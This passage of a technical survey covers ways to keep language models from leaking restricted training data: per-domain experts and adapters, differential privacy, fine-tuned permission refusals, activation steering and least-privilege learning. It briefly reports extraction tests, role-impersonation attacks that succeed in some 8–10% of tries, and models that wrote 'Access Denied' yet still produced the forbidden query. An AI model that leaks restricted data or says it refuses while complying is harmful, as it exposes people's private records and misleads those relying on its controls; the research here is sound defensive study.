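Microsoft says that Copilot Tuning leaves out files that the chosen security groups cannot open, and that it suggests other groups that would allow it to include more. Microsoft still advises customers to "treat each model as a copy of the trained data". If someone changes or deletes a document after training, the model keeps what it learned. Microsoft offered the product as an early-access preview to a limited set of customers and planned to extend access in April 2026.

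A later change to a document's permissions can invalidate the selection of training data. If the invented company restricts one of the 6,000 documents behind its engineering model to executives, the rule requires it to withdraw the model from all 40 engineers or train a new one without that document. If an ACL is incorrect, for example because someone left a salary spreadsheet open to all staff, the selection program will treat the file as safe training material for everyone. Bhatt and colleagues list both changing and incorrect ACLs as further work.

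### Differential privacy and the size of the group

Differential privacy takes another approach, which is to let many people use the model and limit how much any one record can influence it. A randomised training method *A* has this property, with privacy parameter *ε*, if the following holds for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record and any set *O* of possible models:

P[*A*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × P[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *O*]

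When *ε* is 0.01, adding or removing a record can make any result at most about 1% more likely. Smaller values of *ε* give stronger protection. The usual method for neural networks, DP-SGD, limits how far each record can shift the weights in one step and then adds random noise. Its guarantee also includes a small allowance, *δ*, for cases in which the *ε* bound fails.

The guarantee weakens as the number of records that need joint protection grows. Removing one record can change a probability by a factor of up to *e*^0.01, so removing 3,000 finance records one at a time can change it by a factor of up to *e*^(3,000 × 0.01) = *e*^30, or about 10 trillion. The privacy parameter for the group is therefore 30. If a model trained without the finance records had a one-in-ten-trillion chance of revealing the pay policy, a model trained with them could reveal it every time without violating the guarantee.

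Even an *ε* of 0.01 is much stricter than developers normally manage. Noor and colleagues used values from 3 to 8. Tiwari and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning GPT-2 with *ε* = 8 for each record reduced accuracy by 1% to 40%. The domains in their own Reddit data contained between 3,000 and 900,000 records. A developer would need an *ε* of about 0.0003 per record, and much more noise, to bring the group parameter down to 1 for even the smallest of these domains.

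Some secrets would stay protected even with a group parameter of 30. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) show in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that the protection depends on how easily an attacker could guess the secret without the model. Under the strict form of differential privacy defined above, the attacker's chance of success is at most *e*^*ε* times the chance of guessing unaided. For a parameter of 30, that factor is about 10 trillion, which hardly matters for a random 128-bit encryption key because the key is so hard to guess. But if a salary falls into one of 20 bands, an attacker already has a 5% chance of guessing it, so the guarantee adds no protection.

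Che and colleagues also find that simple multiplication overstates how much a model can memorise about a record that appears in several identical copies. Their corrected formula does not help much with large groups. For 3,000 copies with a limit of 0.01 each, it still gives a combined limit above 0.999999, where 1 means no limit.

Differential privacy has a more basic mismatch with access control, because it hides what is peculiar to one record but lets the model learn what many records have in common. In a restricted domain, that common pattern may be what the restriction is meant to protect. For example, differential privacy could hide every individual's salary while the model still learns from 3,000 salary records that the company pays one office less than another.

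### Whether probabilistic protection is good enough

The best evidence for accepting differential privacy comes from Noor and colleagues. They fine-tuned their four models with *ε* = 5 and extracted no email addresses or phone numbers in 9,600 tests, even when a detail appeared 50 times in the training data. With 50 copies, the effective *ε* is 250, which guarantees essentially nothing, so real attacks can extract far less than the theory allows. Limiting each record's influence without adding noise did not prevent extraction, and with Gemma 3 it raised extraction at 50 repetitions from 61.7% to 83.3%.

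The protection lowered scores on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 78.8% to 47.4% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 86.5% to 73.8% for Gemma 2 2B. The experiments covered only small models, short personal details and fairly simple attacks. Noor and colleagues warn that finding no extraction does not prove that extraction is impossible.

Microsoft's rule can also be too strict to use. Suppose a phone maker wants to improve its keyboard by training on messages from a million customers. Nobody is allowed to read all those messages, so under the rule nobody may use the keyboard. Tiwari and colleagues accept that differential privacy may suit cases like this, where each of millions of people has a small domain. They also suggest a compromise called *ε*-non-interference, which allows the probability of an answer to change by a factor of up to *e*^*ε* when the inaccessible domains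 change. Unlike ordinary differential privacy, it applies the limit to whole domains at once. Setting *ε* to zero restores strict non-interference. They leave the design of a useful system to future work.

Bhatt and colleagues reject probabilistic protection for company data. They argue that *ε* often has to be large for the model to be useful, that any positive *ε* permits some leakage, and that protecting whole groups of related records would ruin the model. They give no measurements for the last claim. Noor and colleagues' results suggest that this claim may be too pessimistic for repeated phone numbers, but they did not test whether a model reveals a policy that it has inferred from thousands of documents. Differential privacy also adds noise for everyone, so the finance staff get a worse model of documents they were already allowed to read.

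For a company that already keeps access control lists (ACLs), Bhatt and colleagues make the stronger case on restricted domains. Differential privacy is still useful inside a domain. For example, a hospital could limit a billing model to staff who may read all the billing records, and train it with differential privacy so that it is less likely to reveal one patient's phone number to a clerk working on another patient's bill.

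## Building models whose knowledge can be switched on by permission

A company with 20 domains of data could need up to 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, models to cover every combination of domains a user might be allowed to read. If it trains one module per domain instead, it needs only 20 modules and can switch on the ones each user is allowed to use. Tiwari and colleagues tested this idea with 50 domains, which would otherwise have required up to about 10¹⁵ models.

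The saving comes from combining the modules when a question arrives rather than during training. But modules trained separately may work badly together, and the program that chooses among them can leak restricted data even if the modules don't.

### One expert per domain

The 2023 design starts with a language model trained on public text. The company freezes that model's weights and trains a small adapter, called an expert, on each domain's documents. Each expert depends only on the public model and its own domain's documents, so the company can add a 21st expert without retraining the other 20.

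When a user sends some text, the system takes three steps:

1. It removes every expert that the user has no permission to use.
2. It selects the few remaining experts whose domains best match the text, normally three.
3. It runs the selected experts and combines their predictions of the next word.

In the second step, a public model called BERT turns a sample of the user's text into a list of 768 numbers that represents the text's content. The system has a similar list for each domain and ranks the permitted domains by how closely their lists match the sample's, with a bonus for domains with more training data. Users can also name the project they are working on. The system then looks up which permitted experts best predict that project's documents, and stops with an error if the user doesn't have access to the project.

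In the third step, an expert gets more weight if it has predicted the text well so far. If expert *j* assigned the preceding text a probability of *p*ⱼ, its weight is *p*ⱼ divided by the sum of these probabilities for the selected experts. Suppose there are two experts, and one assigned the text three times the probability the other did, so their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If they then assign the word "invoice" probabilities of 40% and 8%, the combined probability is 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 8% = 32%.

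### How a selector can leak

Many large models already contain experts, because running only a few of them for each word saves computing power. Developers usually train the selector on all the data, along with the experts, which is unsafe for access control even if the system never runs a forbidden expert.

Suppose an engineer may use the engineering and legal experts but not the finance expert. The finance documents discuss a secret project called Falcon. A selector trained on them may learn to send questions about Falcon to the legal expert if they describe it as a lawsuit, or to the engineering expert if they describe it as a new engine. The answer the engineer gets then depends on documents she cannot read, which violates non-interference.

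Tiwari and colleagues avoid this by comparing the text only with permitted domains. But their faster selector, for systems with very many domains, appears to break the rule. It groups all the domains into clusters by similarity, then searches only the cluster nearest to the user's text. It ignores forbidden domains when it calculates the centre of each cluster, but only after using them to form the clusters. A change in the finance documents could therefore move the legal domain to another cluster and alter the engineer's answer.

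Few companies would need the faster selector. With 10,000 domains, comparing the text with every permitted domain took 0.16 seconds, and the system can repeat the comparison in the background while the experts run.

### Results with GPT-2 and OPT

Tiwari and colleagues compared their design with two baselines. The first was the public model alone, which is safe but has no knowledge of the restricted domains. The second was a single model fine-tuned on all the domains together, which is unsafe but shows what the data could contribute. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 50 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words.

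The experiments with the language model GPT-2 used 50 Reddit forums as domains and tested 500 random sets of permissions. With all 50 forums available, the modular system's perplexity was 38% lower than the public model's, while the pooled model's was 48% lower. With only one forum available, the modular system's average reduction was 11.5%. For OPT, another language model, the domains were 79 code repositories in five programming languages. With all the repositories available, the modular system's perplexity was 44% to 62% lower than the public model's, depending on the programming language, while the pooled model's was roughly 75% lower.

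The modular system therefore kept about four-fifths of the benefit of pooling on Reddit and about three-fifths to four-fifths on code. It also did well when the user couldn't access the forum a test passage came from but could access many others, since similar forums could largely replace the missing one.

The design added at most 1.9% to response time, but only because three graphics processors ran the three experts at once. Averaging the experts' weights into one model would avoid the extra hardware, but it reduced perplexity on Reddit by only 29% at best. Both models were small by current standards, and perplexity does not measure whether a model answers questions correctly.

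### FlexOlmo's separately trained experts

*FlexOlmo*, from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, uses the same idea in a much larger model. It also lets organisations contribute to a shared model without giving anyone their data. It starts from a public model with 7 billion weights, trained on 1 trillion tokens of web text.

Each data owner downloads the public model and copies its feed-forward networks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. The owner trains this copy, called an expert, alongside the original on 50 billion tokens of its own data, while the original and the rest of the model stay frozen. The experts remain compatible because every owner trains against the same frozen model. In an early test with four experts, the combined model averaged 46.7 points across the tasks when the experts were trained alongside the frozen original, and 38.8 when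 they were not.

FlexOlmo's router, which selects the experts that process each token, is also made of separate pieces. In each layer, the model represents a token as a list of numbers, *x*. Each expert *i* has its own list, *r*ᵢ, which starts as an average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents and changes during training. The expert's score for the token is *r*ᵢ · *x*, the sum of the products of matching numbers. The developers combine the experts by stacking their lists into one table. For each token, every layer runs the four experts with the highest scores.

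The final model has 37 billion weights, of which 20 billion are active for any token. Besides the public data, it uses seven datasets that stand in for private ones: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, maths and Reddit. The developers tested it on 31 tasks. The table gives some of the scores, alongside the best score any of the seven experts achieved alone.

| Tasks | Public model | Best single expert | FlexOlmo |
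|---|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 68.7 | 64.7 | 70.8 |
| MMLU, a broad exam | 55.9 | 56.5 | 60.4 |
| Maths | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| Average of all groups | 42.4 | 41.8 | 52.4 |

All seven experts scored lower on average than the public model, because each became worse at subjects outside its own data. When combined, they scored 10 points higher than the public model. The combined model was still weaker than the relevant expert at maths, code and poetry, so users who need only one domain may be better off with that domain's expert.

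*FlexOlmo* reports an average relative improvement of 41% over the public model. The averages in its main results show smaller improvements of about 24% for the full model (from 42.4 to 52.4) and about 30% for the version with four experts (from 36.9 to 47.8). Much of the gain comes from maths and code, where the public model did very poorly.

### Whether FlexOlmo's routing meets non-interference

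FlexOlmo's basic version can meet non-interference if the operator removes the forbidden experts and their lists in the router before the router picks its top four experts. Everything that remains, including the router's other lists, then comes from public data and domains that the user may read. If the router chose from all eight experts and then dropped the forbidden ones, a forbidden expert could take a place that would otherwise have gone to a permitted one, and the contents of the restricted data would affect the answer.

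An optional last step can let an owner's private data affect users who have no access to that owner's expert. Each owner trains a classifier to find public documents that resemble its private ones, and the developers use these documents to adjust all the router's lists together. The documents are public, but the private data determined which ones the classifier chose. If a hospital's records were mostly about cancer, its classifier would pick public pages about cancer. The adjustment could then change the routing for users without access to the hospital's expert, and removing that expert later would not undo the change.

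This step raised the full model's average score only from 51.3 to 52.4. An operator who needs strict non-interference can skip it and lose about one point.

The experts also need ordinary file permissions, because each one exposes some of its owner's data to anyone who can copy or query it. In *FlexOlmo*'s extraction test, each model received the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 maths documents and had ten attempts to continue each one. A model trained on the maths data reproduced 1.6% of the documents almost exactly, FlexOlmo with its maths expert reproduced 0.7%, and the public model, which was not trained on the data, reproduced 0.1%. The paper recommends differential privacy for owners with sensitive data.

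### Adapters that carry permissions

FlexOlmo's experts are too large for most companies to train one for every project. Its seven private datasets added about 30 billion weights, or 4.3 billion each. LoRA, a common kind of adapter, is far smaller. It leaves a table of weights *W* unchanged and adds the product of two narrow tables, *B* and *A*, so the model uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a width of 16, *B* and *A* together contain 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many.

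Several projects have used such adapters for access control. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury et al., 2025) describes two of them. AdapterSwap links each access level to a LoRA adapter and combines the permitted adapters when a user makes a request. Permissioned LLMs groups records that require the same credentials and adapts some of the model's weights to each group. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2026) classes both with AC-LoRA, which also uses an adapter for each domain.

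The security argument is the same as for experts. An adapter the system never loads cannot affect the answer, provided that the base model, the selector and everything else all users share were built only from data that everyone may read.

Sun and colleagues object that fixed divisions scale poorly as roles and permission levels multiply. This is not a serious problem when many roles draw on the same few domains, because the number of adapters depends on the number of domains. It becomes serious when permissions divide individual documents, because the company would have to split every record before training. For example, a receptionist may need the address from a patient's record, while a nurse needs the diagnosis.

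### Interference between merged adapters

A user with access to ten domains may need ten adapters. The system could run them separately, which takes more computing power for each adapter added, or merge them into a single adapter. The simplest merge is an average, (*B*₁*A*₁ + … + *B*ₙ*A*ₙ)/*n*, which gives each adapter only 1/*n* of its original effect. The adapters can also interfere with one another, making the merged model worse at each subject than the separate adapters.

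One popular explanation is that adapters interfere when their changes to the weights point in overlapping directions. In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing a plain average with a method that averages the direction and size of the changes separately. If overlapping directions were the main problem, the second method should have done better. They tried both on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using pairs and trios of adapters trained on different categories of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

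The two methods scored almost the same. With two adapters, Llama answered 0.532% of the questions correctly under either method, and Mistral answered 1.236% with the plain average and 1.227% with the alternative. The degree of overlap helped predict when the methods would give similar results but not how good those results would be. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues suggest the interference instead comes from how the model processes the adapters' combined changes, though they did not test this directly.

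The evidence against the popular explanation is weak because the models answered nearly every question wrong. With scores this low, even a much better merging method might not have shown a clear advantage. Merging does seem to reduce accuracy. A single adapter raised Llama's accuracy by 1.14 percentage points on average, so its accuracy with the adapter must have been at least 1.14%. If the two experiments used comparable scores, merging two adapters lost more than half of that accuracy.

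Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues also warn that merged adapters do not provide strong privacy. A test that used the model's confidence to tell which subjects its adapters had covered scored about 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is a reason to treat a loaded adapter as confidential. It does not show that an unloaded adapter leaks, because a user who may read a domain is allowed to receive answers influenced by that domain.

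### Teaching one model to respect permissions

Other methods keep a single shared model and train or steer it to answer according to the user's permissions. These methods don't divide the knowledge, so the model can use all of it for a user with full access. But the model still has the restricted information when it answers other users, and only its behaviour keeps it from revealing that information.

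SudoLM fine-tunes a model to control access to knowledge in its weights. Klisura and colleagues tested similar learned behaviour on databases, where they could check every decision. They gave each of 233 databases four roles, from full access to very little, and wrote permissions for particular tables and columns. A model received a question, the database's layout and the user's permissions. It had to write a query if the user was entitled to the answer and refuse otherwise.

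They tried a single model with instructions, a pair of models in which one wrote the query and the other checked it, and models fine-tuned on examples of permitted and forbidden requests. The F1 score combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of forbidden requests that were refused, and 1 is perfect. A fine-tuned Mistral 7B scored 0.933 on a collection of databases like those in its training. It refused 92.9% of the forbidden requests, so about one in 14 got through. On a second collection, with larger databases and longer policies, its score fell to 0.663. It missed 19% of the forbidden requests there, and 44% of its refusals were wrong. Pairs of models did better on that collection, scoring between 0.816 and 0.852.

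Longer policies caused more mistakes. Klisura and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model wrongly permitted 8% of requests under short policies, 20% under medium ones and 40% under long ones, which averaged 22,700 characters. The exact figures need caution. Under long policies, one pair of models reportedly refused 97.4% of forbidden requests but had a false-permit rate of 33%, and these can't both be right if they describe the same requests. The fine-tuned model's F1 score is also given as 0.548, but its two component rates give about 0.46. Even so, scores fell in all three arrangements as policies grew longer.

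Some models wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the forbidden query anyway. Running every query with the user's own permissions can make this harmless, because the database rejects any request for data the user may not see, but no such check exists for knowledge in a model's weights.

### Steering a model's internal activity

Two 2026 methods modify a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a request, without changing its weights. Both build on the observation that telling a model about a user's permissions shifts its activations in a consistent direction, and they strengthen or correct that shift.

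Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, calculate an average activation, or anchor, for each department. When a request arrives, the system measures how far its activation *h* is from the anchor for the user's department. It answers normally if the distance is small and refuses if it is very large. In between, it pulls *h* towards the permitted anchor *c*ₚ and pushes it away from each forbidden anchor *c*ⱼ:

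*h*′ = *h* + *α*(*c*ₚ − *h*) − *β* Σⱼ(*c*ⱼ − *h*)

The numbers *α* and *β* set the strength of the pull and the push. The test used three models with 7 to 8 billion weights and 11,000 invented questions about five departments. The violation rate was between 0.5% and 0.9%, compared with 1.8% to 3.3% when the models had only written rules to follow. Responses were 10% to 25% slower than those from a model with no permission rules.

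Zhang and colleagues counted violations by looking for restricted terms, so they could have missed paraphrases. Attacks in which a user pretended to have another role succeeded between 8.4% and 10.1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues assume that an attacker can send unlimited requests. If each attempt were independent, ten attempts at the lower rate would have a 58% chance of succeeding at least once.

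PERMIT learns its corrections from examples instead of using averages. It first finds the few directions in which permissions change the activations most. In Qwen2.5-7B, 13 of the 3,584 possible directions accounted for 80% of the variation. PERMIT then trains a correction for each permission level that acts only along these directions. The added weights amount to about 0.002% of the model.

Sun and colleagues tested PERMIT on questions about medical-system documents, with four roles and four permission levels for each. The stronger of its two versions, which shifts the activations, leaked restricted details in 0% of answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The other version, which dampens some directions, leaked them in 0.1% and 11%. With written rules alone, the rates were 9% for Llama and 42.2% for Qwen. When users tried to get Llama to ignore the rules, PERMIT's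 two versions leaked restricted details in 1% and 2.2% of answers.

The prompt in this test contained both the restricted details and the question, so the results don't show how well PERMIT would protect knowledge stored in the model's weights. Sun and colleagues claim no formal guarantee and recommend adding PERMIT to existing access controls. PERMIT seems most useful for the receptionist and the nurse, who need different parts of one document.

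### How the methods compare

The table assumes that anything shared by all users in the first four rows comes from data they may all read.

| Method | What the design guarantees | What only tests can show | Cost of adding a domain | What combining domains loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiwari and colleagues' experts, without clustering | Non-interference | Quality of predictions | One adapter | On Reddit, a 38% reduction in perplexity instead of 48% |
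| *FlexOlmo*, without joint router adjustment | Non-interference, if the operator removes forbidden experts before routing | Quality of answers | About 4.3 billion weights, trained on 50 billion tokens | With four experts, a score of 46.7, against 51.5 for a pooled model with about twice the training computation |
| AdapterSwap, Permissioned LLMs, AC-LoRA | Non-interference, if selection uses only permitted domains | Quality of answers | One adapter | Depends on how the system combines adapters |
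| Merged adapters in Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues' test | Non-interference, if the merge includes only permitted adapters | Quality of answers | One adapter, and new merges for the users who may read it | Possibly more than half of one adapter's benefit |
| SudoLM and the fine-tuned models of Klisura and colleagues | Nothing | Leaks, wrongful refusals and quality | New examples and more fine-tuning | Nothing from separation, but the model may refuse permitted requests |
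| Anchors, by Zhang and colleagues | Nothing | Leaks, resistance to attack and quality | Sample questions, a new anchor and new thresholds | Nothing from separation, but strong steering harms answers |
| PERMIT, by Sun and colleagues | Nothing | Leaks, resistance to attack and quality | Examples and a small correction for each permission level | Nothing from separation, but strong steering harms answers |

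When knowledge is stored in a model's weights, a company has to choose between a guarantee against leaks and unrestricted mixing of knowledge across domains. If a leak would be serious, the company should separate the domains, because a low leak rate in a test is weak evidence that the model would withstand a determined attacker. Training or steering a shared model to withhold information is better suited to information that would do little harm if it leaked, or to a second layer of protection within a domain.

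### What a model cannot learn from separate domains

Separation limits generalisation because some patterns appear only when a model learns from two domains together. Suppose a factory's machines have either old or new valves and either old or new software, and a machine fails when exactly one of the two is new. The engineering department records each machine's valve type, the IT department records its software, and both record whether it failed. If all four combinations are equally common, half the machines with each type of valve or software fail, so a model trained on only one department's records can't predict failures better than chance.

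An expert trained only on the engineering records can therefore do no better than predict a 50% chance of failure, and neither can one trained only on the IT records. Any weighted average of the two predictions is also 50%. A model trained on both sets could in principle match the machine numbers and learn to predict every failure. A manager with permission to read everything would get a worse answer from the modular system than from that model.

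FlexOlmo combines its experts in every layer, so one expert's calculations can feed into another's. This is more flexible than averaging their final predictions, and it may explain why the combined model beat each individual expert on the broad MMLU exam. But none of its experts trained on two private datasets at once, so training would not have taught the model a rule that appears only when the two datasets are combined.

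The published comparisons probably understate this loss. Tiwari and colleagues tested their models on text from one forum or repository at a time. *FlexOlmo* used standard exams and tasks, which do not require facts from two owners' private data. Its comparison with pooled models is also hard to interpret. With optional router adjustment, the four-expert version scored 47.8, compared with 46.3 for a pooled model trained on half the data with a similar budget and 51.5 for one trained on all the data with about twice the computation. None of these tests measured how often people need an answer that depends on a pattern across domains.

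A company can recover some of the loss by training an extra expert on two domains together and switching it on only for people who may read both. This preserves non-interference, but 20 domains have 190 pairs and 1,140 trios, so training an expert for every combination would bring back the original problem. The company would have to choose which combinations matter, such as valves and software, before it knew what patterns they contained.

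## Whether a model can learn only what its task needs

Separating training data by domain controls which records a model learns from, but not what information it learns to extract from them. A model trained only to recognise smiles might also learn features that reveal people's age, race or identity. Researchers have therefore asked whether a model can learn to extract only the information its task requires, which they call least-privilege learning.

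The idea came from a privacy problem with online AI services. Suppose a phone app uses a company's server to check whether the user is smiling. If the phone sends the photo, the company can also use it to learn other things about the user. Instead, the phone could run the first part of the model and send only a representation, the list of numbers that this part computes from the photo. The server would finish the calculation and return the answer. Supporters hoped that developers could train the first part so that the representation revealed the answer and nothing else about the user.

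### Attributes the task did not require

In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained models on simple tasks, then trained a second model to guess an unrelated attribute from the first model's last-layer representation. They also tried suppression, which trains the first model to do its task while preventing a simulated observer from guessing the attribute.

| Task | Attribute guessed | Guess without the representation | Guess with it | Guess with it, after suppression |
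|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a face | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% |
| Gender of a face | Which of 500 people | 1.4% | 33.7% | 30.2% |
| Whether a scene is indoors | Which of 365 kinds of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% |
| Age of a tweet's author | Which of 151 authors | 6.9% | 38.5% | 34.3% |

Race and gender were almost uncorrelated in the photos, so the gender model had not just used race as a clue to gender. Suppression worked best on the scenes. On the tweets, it barely protected the authors, yet it cut the model's accuracy at its own task from 76.2% to 58.0%. Song and Shmatikov also found a way to convert suppressed representations into more revealing ones, which raised the success rate on scenes from 12.6% to 19.7%.

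Even when a gender model was trained on faces of a single race, an observer could use it to tell four races apart with 61% to 62% accuracy. Suppression cannot fix this, because it needs training examples that differ in the attribute the model should hide.

Song and Shmatikov concluded that, for some tasks, a model can't avoid learning more than the task needs. But they tested only one attribute per task and two methods of suppressing the extra learning, so a better method might work.

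### Measuring usefulness and leakage

Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, gave the aim its first precise definition and proved a limit that applies to every training method. Let *X* be the input, *Y* the correct label for the task, *Z* the representation and *S* any other attribute. The utility of *Z* is the improvement it brings in guessing *Y*:

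utility = log₂( P[correct guess of *Y* from *Z*] / P[correct guess of *Y* without *Z*] )

Without *Z*, the best strategy is to always guess the most common label. If half the people in the photos are smiling and the model is right 90% of the time, its utility is log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits.

Some leakage comes from the label itself. A diagnosis of prostate cancer reveals that the patient is male, however carefully engineers designed the model. Stadler and colleagues call this fundamental leakage and set it aside, since a user who wants the answer has to accept it. They compare an observer who knows only the correct label with one who also sees the representation. A representation meets their least-privilege condition with parameter *γ* if, for every attribute *S*:

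P[correct guess of *S* from *Z* and *Y*] / P[correct guess of *S* from *Y*] ≤ 2^*γ*

When *γ* is 0, the representation reveals nothing beyond the label. When *γ* is 1, it can at most double an observer's chance of guessing any attribute.

### The trade-off theorem

Theorem 2 in the paper assumes that every label has a nonzero chance of being correct for every input. Under that assumption, a representation that meets the condition with parameter *γ* can have a utility of at most *γ*. The smile model has a utility of 0.85, so its *γ* must be at least 0.85. This means that for some attribute, the representation raises the chance of a correct guess by a factor of at least about 1.8 (2^0.85) beyond what the label reveals.

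The proof has three steps:

1. The phone computes *Z* from the photo without knowing the label, so *Z* can help someone guess the label only by revealing something about the photo. The utility therefore cannot exceed the maximal leakage, which is the largest gain that *Z* gives an observer about any attribute of the input.
2. Maximal leakage equals log₂ Σ_z max_x P(*z* | *x*). The sum covers all possible representations, and the maximum covers all possible inputs. It depends on which inputs are possible, but not on how likely each one is.
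3. If labels are uncertain, knowing the label does not rule out any input, because even a frowning face might carry the label "smiling". The set of possible inputs stays the same, and so does the maximal leakage. Setting aside what the label reveals therefore does not lower the limit.

### Whether anyone would care about the attribute

The theorem does not show that the leaked attribute matters to anyone. In a hypothetical case, ten workers each label a random tenth of a photo collection as smiling or not smiling. Nine are always right, and the tenth is always wrong. The representation is a single number, 1 for a smile and 0 otherwise, so it matches the label 90% of the time and has a utility of 0.85.

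An observer who knows only the label has a 10% chance of guessing which worker supplied it. An observer who also sees the representation can check whether it agrees with the label. If it does, the worker is one of nine; otherwise, it must be the tenth. This doubles the chance of a correct guess to 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 1 = 20%, as one would expect from the theorem, but the observer has learned about the labelling, not about the person in the photo.

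For an attribute that depends only on the photo, such as race, seeing this representation as well as the label could raise the observer's chance of guessing correctly by a factor of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The increase is small because the label already matches the representation 90% of the time.

The gain can also be tiny even when the factor is large. With a million workers, one of whom is always wrong, the same representation would double the observer's chance from one in a million to two in a million. To learn about real harm, a developer has to test particular attributes.

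### Experiments with facial attributes

Stadler and colleagues tested this with 13,143 face photos from LFWA+, a public collection. They chose 12 attributes that people might disagree about, such as whether someone is smiling or has an oval face. They gave a fifth of the photos to the observer, then trained a small image network on most of the rest to predict one attribute. The observer tried to infer a second attribute, either from the label alone or from the label and the network's last layer. They ran each experiment five times and averaged the results.

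For every task, the observer's gain on at least one other attribute exceeded the model's utility. A network trained to detect smiles helped the observer tell whether a person was white, and one trained to detect oval faces revealed a lot about gender.

Stadler and colleagues then suppressed the attribute that leaked most in each task. That attribute became harder to infer, but in every case the observer's gain on some other attribute still exceeded the utility. With a different suppression method and a dataset on adults' incomes, the gain exceeded the utility for two of the four attributes tested. The pattern also held for a second image network, earlier layers, and the weight updates that users share when they train a model together.

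The photos also give an example of fundamental leakage. The labels "attractive" and "male" had a correlation of −0.31, so even a perfect system that released only the "attractive" label would make a person's gender slightly easier to guess. Stadler and colleagues suggest that providers test for such leaks and tell users about them.

These attributes matter more to people than the identity of a labeller, so in that respect the experiments are more worrying than the theorem. But the experiments compare the observer's gain with the model's utility, and a model that has barely learned its task can fail this comparison while leaking very little. They also used small networks on face images and tabular data, not language models.

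### Where the theorem does not apply

The theorem does not cover tasks where the input fully determines the label. For example, a program can work out from an invoice whether it exceeds £10,000 and send only the answer. The representation is then the label itself, and *γ* is 0. Stadler and colleagues leave open the cases in between, where some inputs rule out some labels.

The assumption of uncertainty is realistic for many judgements about faces or emotions, but the amount of uncertainty makes surprisingly little difference. In the example with a million workers, only one label in a million is wrong, yet the theorem still implies a leak of almost a full bit.

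The theorem also applies only to someone who receives the representation. Someone who sees only a yes-or-no answer can gain at most one bit from it, because the sum in step 2 has two terms and neither can exceed 1. One such answer can therefore at most double the chance of guessing any attribute, whereas a representation of 256 numbers could easily distinguish every photo in the collection. Sending a short answer is much safer than sending a representation, although an observer who can ask many questions may learn something more from each answer.

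### Comparison with local differential privacy

Some supporters hoped that least-privilege learning would reduce accuracy less than differential privacy, which limits how much one record can influence a result. Local differential privacy adds noise before the data leaves the user's device, and requires that no input be more than 2^*ε* times as likely as another to produce a given representation. Stadler and colleagues prove that any representation with this property also meets the least-privilege condition with *γ* = *ε*.

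A representation can meet the condition without satisfying local differential privacy. The one-number smile representation, for example, meets it with *γ* = 1 but does not satisfy local differential privacy for any *ε*, because a smiling face never produces a 0.

Stadler and colleagues conclude that, where their theorem applies, least-privilege learning cannot preserve more utility than differential privacy, but their proof does not go that far. The theorem sets the same upper limit on utility for both, and a method may fall well short of that limit. Under the least-privilege condition with *γ* = 1, the phone can send its smile result unchanged and match the label 90% of the time. Under local differential privacy with *ε* = 1, it would have to flip the result a third of the time, and its accuracy would fall to about 63%. Local differential privacy does give stronger protection in return,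 because it covers every pair of inputs, while the least-privilege condition averages over the population.

### Hiding one named attribute

Later work has mostly pursued the smaller goal of hiding a single attribute named by the developer. In principle, this can be done with very little loss of other information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) calculates the most information a representation can keep about a record while hiding one attribute completely. This maximum equals the uncertainty that remains about the record once the attribute is known.

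For example, it takes 10 bits to identify one of 1,024 equally likely records. If half the records come from each of two groups, hiding the group removes 1 bit and can leave the other 9. A program could pair each record in one group with a record in the other and release only the pair's number. Not every dataset allows a method to reach the limit. *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (2026) points out that a representation can hide an attribute perfectly and still be useless for the task.

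It is easy to overestimate how well an attribute has been hidden. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) examines LEACE, a method that removes whatever a linear classifier (one that uses a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation) could detect about an attribute. Across 85 pairs of facial attributes and four models, a linear classifier applied after LEACE scored between 0.54 and 0.55 on new photos, where 0.5 is chance. A small neural network scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on the same representations.

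Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, addressed this weakness by reducing, in small steps, every kind of statistical dependence they could measure. In one test, they removed gender from representations of short biographies while trying to preserve each person's profession. Across three datasets, observers could still guess the removed attribute with accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best earlier methods, but close to chance after the new one. With a DeepSeek model of 7 billion weights, the new method achieved this with only a mild loss of accuracy on professions, as long as it could use the correct professions while removing gender.

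Akbari and colleagues argue that the accuracy lost by hiding an attribute may depend on how a particular model mixes information, and need not reflect a real link between the attribute and the task. This does not contradict Theorem 2, which concerns hiding every attribute at once. Their results also depend on good data, since hiding race reduced accuracy more when they skewed the sample so that race and sentiment were correlated.

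*Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025) similarly adapts differential privacy to protect only chosen features of each record. For those features, it limits an observer's success as much as ordinary differential privacy does with the same parameter. None of these methods protects an attribute that has not been named. Developers should therefore start with the attributes whose exposure would do the most harm, and test the protection with the strongest classifiers available.

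### Models with no single task

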